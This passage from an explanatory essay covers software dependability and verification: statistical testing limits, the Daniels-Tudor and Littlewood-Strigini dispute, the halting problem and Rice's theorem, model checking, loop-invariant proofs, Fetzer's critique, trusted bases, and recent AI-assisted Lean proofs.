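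Voting can still be worthwhile. Les Hatton's reanalysis of the Knight and Leveson data, reported by Daniels and Tudor, found that a three-version system was on average five to nine times as reliable as a single version, though this is far short of the factor of several hundred that independence would give at those failure rates. Cost used to limit the method to safety-critical work. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), large language models have made programs so cheap to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. Lower cost does not make the versions more independent, and those from one model may well share its mistakes.

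### What a clean record proves

Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask directly how likely a program is to keep working, given its record. This requires a starting belief about the failure rate, which the evidence then revises, as in all Bayesian statistics. They looked for a starting point that came as close as possible to ignorance, and chose one that treats all failure rates alike. After t<sub>0</sub> hours without failure, the probability of surviving t more hours is then

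t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. Its chance of running for a million more is about one in a thousand. Testers would have to observe a billion hours without failure before the program had an even chance of running for another billion.

A tester who is more confident in a program before a test will be more confident after it, but most of that confidence was there before the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program is required to have a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test. The tester can conclude that it meets the requirement only if they already gave it a 46 percent chance before the test, so the test added four percentage points.

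A company's record also provides too little evidence. If a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and we start with no opinion of the method, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next attempt still has a one in twelve chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could confirm ultra-high dependability in a system that relies on complex software until the system had been used extensively. They suggested designing the surrounding system so that it does not need software that dependable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did this by never assuming that safety-critical software was better than 10<sup>−4</sup> failures per demand and relying on other safety mechanisms for the remaining dependability.

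Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they ever set a fixed limit such as 10<sup>−4</sup> or 10<sup>−5</sup>, although many readers took such numbers for a law of nature. They had argued that each kind of evidence can support claims only up to some limit, which depends on the system, the money available and the state of technology. Faster computers had already extended that limit by letting engineers run very long tests on emulators, programs that imitate the real hardware. Ten thousand emulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would complete 4.6 billion hours of testing in just over six months.

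Littlewood and Strigini warn that other doubts then dominate, such as whether the test oracle and the software that runs the tests can be trusted. The oracle would have to catch even a single wrong output in 4.6 billion simulated hours for those hours to support the airliner requirement. The simulated flights would also have to include dangerous situations as often as real flights do, and some of those may be situations nobody has thought of. Littlewood and Strigini say that if they were rewriting the 1993 paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a claim, given doubts like these.

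### The counter and the leap day

Daniels and Tudor reopened the argument in 2022 in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. They object to the failure-free rule's assumption that demands on a program form a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials that all have the same chance of success. They point out that most programs keep data from one run to the next. A program might, for example, add one to a 16-bit counter on every run. When the counter passes its maximum of 65,535, it wraps round to zero and causes a wrong output. After 65,535 successes, the rule would give 99 percent confidence in a failure probability below about 7 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, even though the next run is certain to fail.

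Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that Daniels and Tudor never defined a trial, which needs a known starting state as well as an input and an outcome. If the computer clears its memory before each demand, as an emergency shutdown device can, the counter always starts from zero and earlier runs cannot affect later ones. If the memory is not cleared, the runs are not Bernoulli trials, and nobody should have applied the rule. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, add that they explained in 1997 how to handle stored state, and that statisticians have more general models for cases where the simple one does not fit.

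This defends the mathematics, but testers still have to make the tests match real use, which the mathematics cannot do for them. If they clear the memory before every test and users never clear it, the tests will never reach the fault. Somebody has to know that the program keeps a counter, or at least make sure that it restarts in service exactly as it did in testing.

Daniels and Tudor's other main example is a program that mishandles 29 February. Had it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. They say its users would have had high confidence in it, yet it would have failed the next day. Littlewood and Strigini call this a "textbook mistake", because the tests must sample all the dates on which the program will run. Ladkin argues that when the date is an input, future dates lie wholly outside the observed operational profile,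 so no conclusion about them follows. He suggests isolating the date-dependent part of the program and analysing it without running it. Testers could also set the clock to random future dates. About 6,700 such tests would have a 99 percent chance of including a leap day.

For a single copy, the rule is less misleading here than Daniels and Tudor imply. From 35,040 hours without failure, it gives 99 percent confidence that the rate is below about one failure in 7,600 hours, and a program that fails once every four years meets that bound. The problem arises when hours are added up across copies. A thousand copies running together for the same four years would accumulate 35 million hours and support a bound a thousand times lower, yet they would all fail on the same morning. This partly supports another of Daniels and Tudor's objections, that a million copies running for an hour are not equivalent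 to one copy running for a million hours. Ladkin replies that the two are the same, or nearly so, if one counts trials instead of hours. That is right for trials that start afresh and share nothing, but copies that share a calendar are not independent.

It can also be hard to know what a program's inputs are. Ladkin retells a story in which experimenters jammed the satellite navigation signals on a ship in the North Sea, and the radar stopped working. The manufacturer said the radar did not use satellite navigation, but one small component turned out to take its timing from the signals. Years of good service with the signals present would not have revealed this dependence. Malicious inputs are another problem. Daniels and Tudor mention hidden features that an attacker can trigger at will, and Ladkin concedes that triggers that do not arrive by chance are difficult to model.

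Both sides accept that statistics cannot establish a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> failures per hour before a system enters service, and Ladkin agrees that nobody should simply look up a number in the IEC table. They differ over less strict requirements. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, whose software-based protection system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand and was backed up by a separate hard-wired system. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software met this requirement. Showing this takes only about 4,600 demands without a failure. Demands on such a system are rare and far apart, so they are plausibly independent. An example like this refutes the general claim that the Bernoulli model is "fundamentally flawed".

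Daniels and Tudor propose relying instead on good development practice, including formal proof. They point out that airliner software has followed one standard, in versions called DO-178B and DO-178C, for nearly 30 years. In that time, they say, no airliner in passenger service has been lost because such software failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini find the record impressive but note that this is also a statistical argument, though a vague one. It can be made more precise using Daniels and Tudor's count of 27,012 jets in service. At roughly 3,300 flying hours a year each, the rate implied by the 1993 fleet calculation, those jets log about 90 million hours a year and would take about 50 years to reach 4.6 billion. They also run many different programs, and one program's record is weak evidence about another without some measure of how alike they are.

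### The chance that a program has no faults

Test results can go further in combination with other evidence, provided that it is evidence of the right kind. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, observe that when engineers add another review or proof to a critical program, they seldom think of it as lowering the failure rate. They hope to leave no dangerous faults at all. If P<sub>0</sub> is the probability that they have succeeded, and a faulty program fails on each demand with probability p, the chance of surviving T demands is

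P<sub>0</sub> + (1 − P<sub>0</sub>)(1 − p)<sup>T</sup>

The second term shrinks towards zero as demands accumulate, but the first stays constant. P<sub>0</sub> hardly matters for a reactor protection system that faces 60 demands in its lifetime, because a failure probability of one in a thousand per demand already gives a 94 percent chance of no failures. But all the aircraft of one airliner type may make 3.6 million flights in total, and even a failure probability of one in ten million per flight gives only a 70 percent chance of no failures. If there is also a 90 percent chance that the software has no fault that could cause such a failure, the chance of no failures rises to 97 percent.

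Testing is therefore good at ruling out faults that cause frequent failures, but ruling out rarer ones requires an argument that the program has no faults at all. Suppose a program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in a thousand demands. After 4,603 demands without a failure, the probability that it is perfect is 99 percent. If the alternative is a program that fails once in ten million demands, the same tests leave that probability at almost exactly 50 percent.

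Such arguments are plausible only in special cases. Bertolino and Strigini give two examples: a program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a limit, and a proof that rules out one particular kind of dangerous behaviour. Even then, P<sub>0</sub> should come from experience, such as how often similar proofs have missed a fault. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting those figures.

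Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a design that makes good use of a modest P<sub>0</sub>. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with two channels. The main channel is complex, and testing shows that it fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. The second channel does almost nothing except bring the system to a safe state, and it is so simple that the chance it contains any fault is also about one in a thousand. The two figures can be multiplied to give one in a million, even if the same inputs are difficult for both channels, because the calculation already assumes that a faulty second channel fails whenever the main one does.

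Both channels may still be built on the same misunderstanding of the requirements. The chapter allows 10<sup>−5</sup> for such common causes, which brings the total to about 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Making either channel ten times better would only reduce the total to about 1.01 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from mistakes the channels share, and a test oracle built on the same misunderstanding would pass them both.

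## Whether a general method of verification is possible

Testing can bound how often a program fails, but showing that it never fails requires reasoning about every possible run. Ideally a computer would do this reasoning, using one general method for all programs and specifications. Mathematicians have proved that no such method can exist. Some people draw a much stronger conclusion from this. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, the engineer David Crocker (2019) recalls hearing several times that "the Halting Problem proves that you can't prove software is correct".

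### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. The billing program always stops, because it has no loops. Other short programs are much harder to judge. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and in 2016 mathematicians had been trying to prove the conjecture for more than 270 years. A general method for the halting problem would have settled it.

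To see why there is no such method, suppose that somebody had written a tester, `halts(p, x)`, which always returns true if program p stops on input x and false if it doesn't. A program is a piece of text, so it can be an input to another program, or even to itself. The following program would then be easy to write:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass
    return
```

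The program `contrary` takes the text of a program p and uses the tester to check whether p would stop if given its own text as input. If the tester returns true, meaning that p would stop, `contrary` loops forever. If it returns false, `contrary` stops. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what the tester's result indicates, so the tester is wrong either way. Therefore no tester is always right.

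Textbooks usually credit this result to a 1936 paper by Alan Turing. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the argument nor the term "halting problem" in that paper. Turing designed his machines to run forever and proved that no method can always tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene gave the argument above in a 1952 book, and the name first appeared in a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

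For each tester, the proof gives a program that defeats it, but it doesn't give a single program that defeats every tester. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, suggest that an engineer might therefore exclude self-referential tasks and carry on. Some of the remaining tasks would still be hard, such as the Goldbach search, which refers neither to itself nor to a tester.

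### Rice's theorem

The same difficulty affects the many specifications that don't mention stopping. Rice (1953), in *Classes of recursively enumerable sets and their decision problems*, proved the general result for the sets of numbers that programs can list. For programs, it means that if some have a behavioural property and others lack it, no general method can always tell which programs have it.

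The proof turns any such method into a halting tester. Suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program bills every order correctly. To find out whether some program `a` stops on input `i`, write this program and give its text to the checker:

```
def t(price, quantity):
    a(i)
    return correct_bill(price, quantity)
```

If `a` stops on `i`, `t` then bills every order correctly, and otherwise it never bills anything. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on `t` to determine, without running `t`, whether `a` stops on `i`, which no method can always do. The same argument works for other properties. Some of these, such as never overcharging, hold for any program that produces no output. For those, the last line of `t` should overcharge, so that `t` has the property only if `a` runs forever.

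Rice's theorem covers only what programs do, not their text. A tool can easily tell, for example, whether a program's text contains the word "if". Rice also wrote that there would of course be "special methods for particular functions", and the two-case proof for the billing program is one of them.

These theorems rule out the general method, the most ambitious of the three standards of verification. Certainty about one given program is still possible in many cases, but not all. One can write a program that lists every consequence of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that the axioms then cannot prove that it does. In *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, the programmer Ron Pressler (2016) describes a machine that Stefan O'Rear built on this principle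 and compares its size to that of a Python program of 100 to 200 lines. Stronger axioms can settle whether such a program stops, for anyone willing to trust them, so Pressler goes too far in concluding that mathematics can never determine what it does.

The theorems do not affect the remaining standard, which is justified confidence that a program fails no more often than a stated rate. A tester who runs 46,050 randomly chosen orders without a failure does not need a method that works for every program.

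### Finite memory and state explosion

Both theorems assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a fixed amount, so it can be in only finitely many states. If a program that receives no further input returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. A tester can therefore run the program and record each state until the program either stops or repeats one. This always works, given enough time. The contradiction with `contrary` does not arise because the tester needs more memory than the programs it tests, so none of those programs can contain the tester.

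This method is hopeless for most programs because every extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. *State explosion* (Tripakis, 2019) illustrates this with hardware. Ten flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each, have 1,024 possible states, which a model checker can search easily. The smallest and fastest cache of a single core in an Intel Core i7 processor holds 64 kibibytes, or 524,288 bits, so the number of its possible states has about 158,000 digits.

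No tester can always avoid the work of running the program. Suppose a tester could always determine, in well under n steps, whether a program stops within n steps. A timed version of `contrary` could call the tester on itself, then wait for n steps if the result is true and stop at once if it is false, so the tester would be wrong either way. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published a rigorous version of this argument in 1965, allowing for the extra steps that one program needs to simulate another. Pressler also cites Philippe Schnoebelen's finding that, in the worst case, huge systems with short descriptions, such as those defined by short programs, are no easier to check than other huge systems.

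But these limits apply to the worst case. In *Model Checking*, Edmund Clarke looks back on 27 years of work on the method he helped to invent. He calls state explosion inevitable in the worst case but reports considerable progress on kinds of system that are common in practice. Symons and Horner mention that model checkers have verified circuits with at least 10<sup>50</sup> states. Visiting those states one at a time, at a billion a second, would take more than 10<sup>23</sup> times the age of the universe, so the tools must handle enormous numbers of states together.

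### The argument from infinitely many models

Symons and Horner wanted an impossibility proof that would hold even if the halting problem were solvable. They ask five things of a verification method:

- Its cost should grow less than exponentially with the size of the program.
- It should not depend on inspiration or lucky guesses.
- A computer should be able to carry it out.
- It should handle programs that run at the same time.
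- It should finish in finite time.

They accept that model checking does all this for some systems, but they claim that no method can always finish in finite time if the specification includes arithmetic.

In this argument, as in logic generally, a model of a set of axioms is any collection of objects for which the axioms are true. This differs from the model that a model checker searches. Symons and Horner use Robinson arithmetic, a short list of axioms about zero, the successor of a number (the next one up), addition and multiplication. The ordinary whole numbers from zero upwards are a model of it. So are the whole numbers together with an extra object, ∞, that is its own successor, which the axioms allow. Robinson arithmetic is first-order, meaning that its axioms can be used to state facts about all numbers but not about all sets of numbers. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, first-order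 axioms that have an infinite model have models of every infinite size. There are infinitely many infinite sizes, so Robinson arithmetic has infinitely many models.

Symons and Horner then say that a program satisfies a specification only if every model of the specification is homomorphic to some model of the program, meaning that it can be mapped into that model in a way that preserves its structure. A specification that includes arithmetic has infinitely many models. Because programmers make mistakes, Symons and Horner say, success with one model does not guarantee success with the next, so each must be checked separately. If every check takes at least some minimum time, checking them all takes forever. In their introduction they conclude that no software that must implement arithmetic can be "completely verified", and they think this includes virtually all business and scientific software.

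The mistake is in the claim that each model needs its own check. Take two of the axioms:

x + 0 = x

x + next(y) = next(x + y)

These imply that 2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4. The proof uses only the axioms and the definitions of the numerals, so the result holds for the ordinary whole numbers, the version with ∞, and every other model. Logicians call this property of proofs soundness. One short proof covers infinitely many models, much as 200 short cases covered 10<sup>30</sup> paths in the program with 100 measurements.

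A finite proof can even establish Symons and Horner's condition. If we describe the program in a finite list of statements and prove each one from the specification, then every model of the specification is also a model of the program, so each model corresponds to itself. The programmer's fallibility doesn't prevent this, because the proof is about the program as written. If the program contains a relevant mistake, the proof fails, as it did for the billing program.

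The condition is also too strict. Suppose the shop's specification let the programmer round a fraction of a penny up or down. For an order of £100.05, a bill of £90.04 or £90.05 would then be acceptable. A program that always charges £90.05 for this order satisfies the specification. But it would fail Symons and Horner's test, because some models of the specification have a bill of £90.04 and no model of the program matches them. Engineers normally reason in the other direction, by showing that the specification follows from a description of the program.

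The argument would also fail if the halting problem could be solved. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any first-order statement that is true in every model of a set of first-order axioms can be proved from those axioms. A program that searches through all possible proofs for a proof of the specification will therefore stop if the specification holds in every model of the software's description, and run forever if it doesn't. A halting tester could determine which in finite time, however many models there were.

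A reviewer of the paper objected that models with extra objects like ∞ are not what people mean by arithmetic. Symons and Horner reply that they are discussing every possible specification, and that a specification could in principle include the strange models. They also offer a version of the argument that is supposed to use only ordinary numbers. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, there is a sentence G that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. Adding G to the axioms gives one theory, and adding its negation gives another. Each has its own models and another undecided sentence, so the splitting can continue forever. The reviewer also objected that all models of Robinson arithmetic satisfy the same sentences, so checking one would be enough. Symons and Horner answer that two infinite models can satisfy the same sentences and still differ in structure.

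The reviewer was wrong that the models all satisfy the same sentences. "No number is its own successor" is true of the ordinary whole numbers but false of the version with ∞. Symons and Horner's second version has a similar problem. G is either true or false of the ordinary whole numbers, so they can be a model of only one of the two theories, and the other has only strange models. Their last reply doesn't help much either, because a specification in this language consists of sentences and so cannot require a structural difference that no sentence expresses.

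The strange model with ∞ satisfies Robinson's axioms, so nobody can prove from them that no number is its own successor, although this is true of ordinary numbers. A program that relied on this fact could be correct without being provably correct from those axioms. The usual remedy is to add induction, the principle that a property holds for every number if it holds for zero and if, whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next. Gödel's theorem implies that some truths will still be unprovable, but an engineer needs only the ones that bear on the program. Much ordinary software does not implement Robinson arithmetic anyway. A Java program that starts at zero and keeps adding one to a standard 32-bit integer eventually gets back to zero, which the axioms rule out.

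Symons and Horner are right that there is no general method of verification, but this already followed from the undecidability of the halting problem. They acknowledge that probably no working scientist in the field was looking for such a method, and say that their target is the philosophical ideal of software known to be free of errors.

### What the theorems leave open

Rice's theorem does not rule out a tool that is never wrong but sometimes returns "don't know". One way to build such a tool is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s. Pressler illustrates it with a program like this:

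```
while True:
    if x % 2 == 0:
        x = x // 2
    else:
        x = x + 1
```

On each pass through its loop, the program halves x if x is even and adds one if x is odd. If x can be any whole number, the program has infinitely many states. A tool that tracks only whether x is even, odd or unknown has just a few states to search, and it can establish that x is always even when the program halves it. But half of an even number may be even or odd, so the tool has to return "don't know" when asked whether x is always even at the top of the loop.

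Automatic tools now handle many realistic questions. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a competition with 61 tools and 36,402 tasks about C programs. The tasks covered six properties, including whether a program uses memory safely, whether its arithmetic can overflow, and whether it always stops, which no tool can decide in general. According to SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026), the tool CPAchecker got full marks on a set of 3,271 memory-safety tasks. It also won the category about whether a program can ever reach a forbidden function, but with only 12,866 of a possible 23,331 points. Wrong answers lose points, and another tool, Infer, gave enough of them to finish that category with −131,447.

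Another option is to restrict the programming language, but this can help less than expected. If every loop must count down from a number fixed when the loop starts, every program stops and the halting problem disappears. Pressler gives a ten-line program in this style that takes an even number and crashes if it is not the sum of two primes. It stops on every input, but proving that it never crashes means proving Goldbach's conjecture. More generally, *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) notes that no method can always tell whether a function from a large class of this kind ever returns zero. The difficulty is in proving a claim about all inputs, since any single input can be checked by running the program. A restriction aimed at one property can do better, such as Java's rule against using a variable that has no value.

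Programmers can also supply a proof with the program. A machine can always check a finished proof by comparing each step with the rules of logic, even though no machine can find a proof for every correct program. Pressler observes that people who work this way write the program and the proof together, and often limit the program severely to make the proof possible. For example, if they can't see why a loop stops, they can write a different one. Working this way takes a great deal of human work. In 2016 Pressler judged it very costly, but no more so than the methods the defence industry was already using for its most critical software.

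## What a proof about a program establishes

No general method can verify every program, but a proof about a particular program can be short. It is less obvious what such a proof establishes about the computer that runs the program.

### A proof in four steps

The billing program uses Python's whole-number division to find a tenth of the total. A computer that could only add and subtract could divide a by b by taking b away from a until what was left was smaller than b:

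```
q, r = 0, a
while r >= b:
    q, r = q + 1, r - b
```

Here q counts the subtractions and r is what is left. If a is 17 and b is 5, r goes from 17 to 12, then 7, then 2, and q ends at 3, so the program correctly gives 3 remainder 2.

The specification has two parts. The precondition is what must be true before the program starts: a and b are whole numbers, a is at least 0 and b is at least 1. The postcondition is what must be true when it finishes:

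a = q × b + r, and 0 ≤ r < b

There are infinitely many pairs of numbers to divide, and the number of passes through the loop has no limit, so a proof cannot go through the passes one at a time. Instead it uses a loop invariant, a fact that is true before the first pass and after every pass. For this program the invariant is

a = q × b + r, and r ≥ 0

In the example, 17 = 0 × 5 + 17 = 1 × 5 + 12 = 2 × 5 + 7 = 3 × 5 + 2. The proof for all numbers has four steps:

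- Before the first pass, q is 0 and r is a, so q × b + r = a. The precondition makes a at least 0, so r is too.
- If the invariant is true when a pass begins, it is still true when the pass ends. The new values are q + 1 and r − b, and (q + 1) × b + (r − b) = q × b + r = a. The pass began only because r was at least b, so r − b is not negative.
- The loop ends only when r is less than b. Together with the invariant, this gives the postcondition.
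- The loop does end. Each pass lowers r by at least 1, and r never falls below zero, so there are at most a passes.

The last step settles a question about this program that no method can settle for all programs. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare published general rules for such proofs in the late 1960s. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) that Alan Turing had already proved a small program correct in much the same way in the 1940s.

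The proof depends on both the precondition and the postcondition. If b is 0, r never shrinks and the program runs forever, but the precondition excludes this case. If the postcondition left out the requirement that r be less than b, a program that set q to 0 and r to a and then stopped would also satisfy it.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs of real programs would never give anyone much confidence, because they would not go through the social process that leads mathematicians to trust a theorem. In mathematics, they said, a written proof does not settle whether a theorem is true. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, American and Japanese groups announced contradictory results about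 the same topological object, and neither could find a mistake in the other's proof. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues listen to the proof, referees read it, and others restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it, which tends to expose mistakes.

De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs would get none of this attention, because they are "long and involved but shallow". They imagined a programmer who gives an automatic verifier 300 lines of code and returns hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read the proof, so believing it would be an act of faith. Real programs also keep changing, and De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think a proof would still hold after a one-line change.

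McCarthy answered that people in the field had always expected the proofs to be too long and dull to check by hand, and wanted proofs that a computer could check. A proof checker applies the same rules to every line, however long the proof, so it would have stopped at a gap like Kempe's.

A checker also helps when a program changes, because it can go through the whole proof again and find the step that fails. Suppose somebody edits the division program and types "greater than" in place of "greater than or equal to", the same slip as in the billing program. Steps one, two and four of the proof still work, but step three fails because the loop can now end with r equal to b. Dividing 15 by 5 then gives 2 remainder 5. In a large system, a one-line change can spoil much more of the proof, and somebody has to repair it, so the objection is about how much work the repair takes.

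Mathematicians now rely on proof checkers. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The theorem implies that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits cannot, for most strings, use exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its research system, running an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic, had a complete proof on the third day, and that the proof checker Lean accepted it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who had posed the problem, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and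 understood it. Four researchers had already written an exposition of the proof for others.

Many other recent proofs have been checked only by machine. OpenAI, another AI company, released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, some with Lean certificates. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. The following month Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. That proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes. Reading it at ten seconds a line, without a break, would take five and a half years. De Millo and colleagues were right that people would not read such proofs, but wrong to conclude that an unread proof is worthless.

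If nobody understands a proof, that matters less when the proof is about a program than when it is about mathematics. Mathematicians lose something in that case, because they want to know why the theorem is true and what else its ideas can be used for. Someone who uses a program to divide two numbers only wants the answer to be right.

People still have to read the statement of the theorem. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), warns that Lean proofs are "highly sensitive to how you've formulated the theorem statement" and that human experts often have to check the formulation. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture fits in one sentence, and specialists had studied it for years, but software specifications can fill volumes. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. If a specification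 is as long and odd as the program, a proof that the two agree may only show that both contain the same mistake.

Leslie Lamport, who developed TLA+, objected to the 1979 paper when it appeared. He later wrote, in *Letter to the Editor*, that it offered a false choice between ignoring verification and taking a completely unrealistic view of it. He conceded that quite a few people had held the unrealistic view.

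### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer started an angrier dispute with *Program verification* (1988). He thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. Three of his critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, summarised his case in a form that the logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, repeats:

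- The purpose of program verification is to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing how a program performs.
- This is possible for algorithms, which a machine cannot execute, but not for programs, which it can.
- People have little to gain and much to lose by trying to guarantee the reliability of programs when no guarantees are available.

Fetzer called the summary reasonable, as long as the purpose it mentions was understood to be the one that verification's supporters had adopted.

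Most of the argument depends on the difference between algorithms and programs. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, so reasoning alone can establish its properties. But a running program is part of a physical system, and people can learn how physical systems behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. The four-step proof shows that dividing 17 by 5 through repeated subtraction gives 3 remainder 2, but it can't show that a particular laptop will display those numbers, since it might overheat.

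Fetzer's main target was Hoare, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" could in principle be deduced from its text. Hoare was more careful in a passage that Rapaport (2007) quotes in *Can Programs Be Verified?*. There Hoare expected that proofs about the program, compiler and hardware would allow predictions "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics", so he accepted most of Fetzer's point.

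In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists objected that nobody had published the claim Fetzer was attacking, that verification could guarantee absolutely what a program would do on real hardware. They called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra had expressed the idea, if not in those words. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is not conclusive. If his critics wanted only relative verification, they had little to disagree with him about. But some supporters of verification wanted more. McCarthy, who rejected Fetzer's conclusion, wrote that the goal was "to eliminate testing the program on cases", which a proof about an abstract program could not justify by itself.

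The better replies accepted that certainty was impossible but denied that this made verification pointless. Bevier, Smith and Young pointed out that a physical AND gate, a circuit designed to output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart. But the difference is small, and anyone who dismissed the mathematics because of it would have to dismiss physics too. Barwise likewise regarded verification as applied mathematics. He thought the mathematical models of computers were unusually good because people had built the computers and knew how they worked. He also warned both sides against confusing a model with the thing it represents, which he called the Fallacy of Identification.

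Ladkin offered a much shorter refutation in 2019. Some specifications rule nothing out, so one step of logic proves that any program meets them, even one running on a real machine. This refutes the claim that no running program can be verified against any specification. But such specifications are useless, and Fetzer's point still holds for the specifications people care about.

Lawrence Paulson, who had signed one of the 1989 letters, returned to the argument in 2025 in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. He compares program proofs with Newton's theorems about the planets. Those theorems are about a mathematical model, but they are accurate enough to land people on the Moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. He asked Gerwin Klein what his team still tests in seL4, an operating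 system kernel with a full proof of its functions. Klein's list included code the proof assumes is correct, configurations it does not cover, speed, and whether the kernel's interface is the one its designers intended.

Fetzer was right that a proof cannot make anyone certain about a running machine. A proof establishes that the program meets its specification whenever the proof's assumptions are true, so the program can fail only when an assumption is false. If at most one run in a million has any false assumption, the program fails in at most one run in a million. The least demanding standard of verification requires this kind of justified confidence, but people still have to learn from experience how often the assumptions fail.

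### The trusted base

Everything that a proof takes for granted is its trusted base. McCarthy listed what could still go wrong with a verified program:

- The machine may break down.
- The manual may describe the machine's instructions incorrectly.
- The compiler, which translates the program into those instructions, may contain a fault.
- The proof checker may accept a bad proof.
- The specification may not describe what the customer wanted.

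The proof of the division program also assumed that whole numbers behave as they do in arithmetic. Python's do, until the computer runs out of memory. Java's ordinary whole numbers have a maximum, but the division program is still safe because the invariant keeps q and r from exceeding a. Binary search can overflow, and Jon Bentley's proof missed this because it ignored the maximum.

Engineers can make the trusted base smaller by proving more, for example that the compiler translates correctly or that a chip's design matches its manual. They cannot remove it altogether, because they still have to trust that the physical chip works.

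McCarthy had an answer to the regress of checkers before Symons and Horner raised it. One checker can check many proofs, so it is worth a lot of human effort to get it right. People can also use it to check a proof of its own correctness. He admitted that this self-check is not conclusive, but thought a fault was unlikely to be exactly the kind that would make the checker wrongly accept that proof.

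Many programs use the same chips, compilers and checkers, so a fault in one of these has far more chances to show up than a fault in a program that only one organization uses. A proof that shifts doubt from the program to this trusted base is therefore useful, even though some doubt remains. Paulson reports that the faults people find in verified systems tend to be outside the verified code.

### From the specification to the airport

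No proof checker can determine whether a specification describes what people need. De Millo and colleagues explain that because the need is informal and the program is formal, at least one step between them must be informal.

McCarthy's example is a program that helps control landings at an airport. It receives requests to land, detects when an aircraft has landed and left the runway, and tells pilots when they may land. One specification could be that the program never clears an aircraft to land until it has detected that the previous one has left the runway. This is a statement about the program's inputs and outputs, and a programmer could prove it from the program's text and the rules of the programming language. But the program's purpose is safe landings, which also require the sensors to be right, the radio to work, the pilots to obey and every aircraft in the area to use the system.

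McCarthy compared the difference between the two requirements to the difference between ordering someone to do something and getting them to do it. He thought discussions of specifications for such programs were "doomed to confusion" without such a distinction.

Engineers can extend the proof by writing down their assumptions about the airport. They can then prove that if the sensors and pilots behave as described, and the program meets its specification, two aircraft will never be on the runway at once. Michael Jackson (2006), in *What can we expect from program verification?*, describes several ways of doing this. (He is not the Daniel Jackson who wrote *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*.) He warns that any formal description of the physical world will be imperfect, since there is no end to the things that can go wrong. A fuel truck might stop on the runway, and if nobody had thought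 of trucks, the proof would still succeed. Writing the assumptions down at least gives someone who knows airports a chance to ask about trucks. Engineers had no such warning before the Warsaw landing, where the software met its requirement.

### An assumption in mathematics

Fetzer argued that proof can give certainty in mathematics but not about the physical world. However, proofs about software can also rest on unproved mathematical assumptions, which can turn out to be false.

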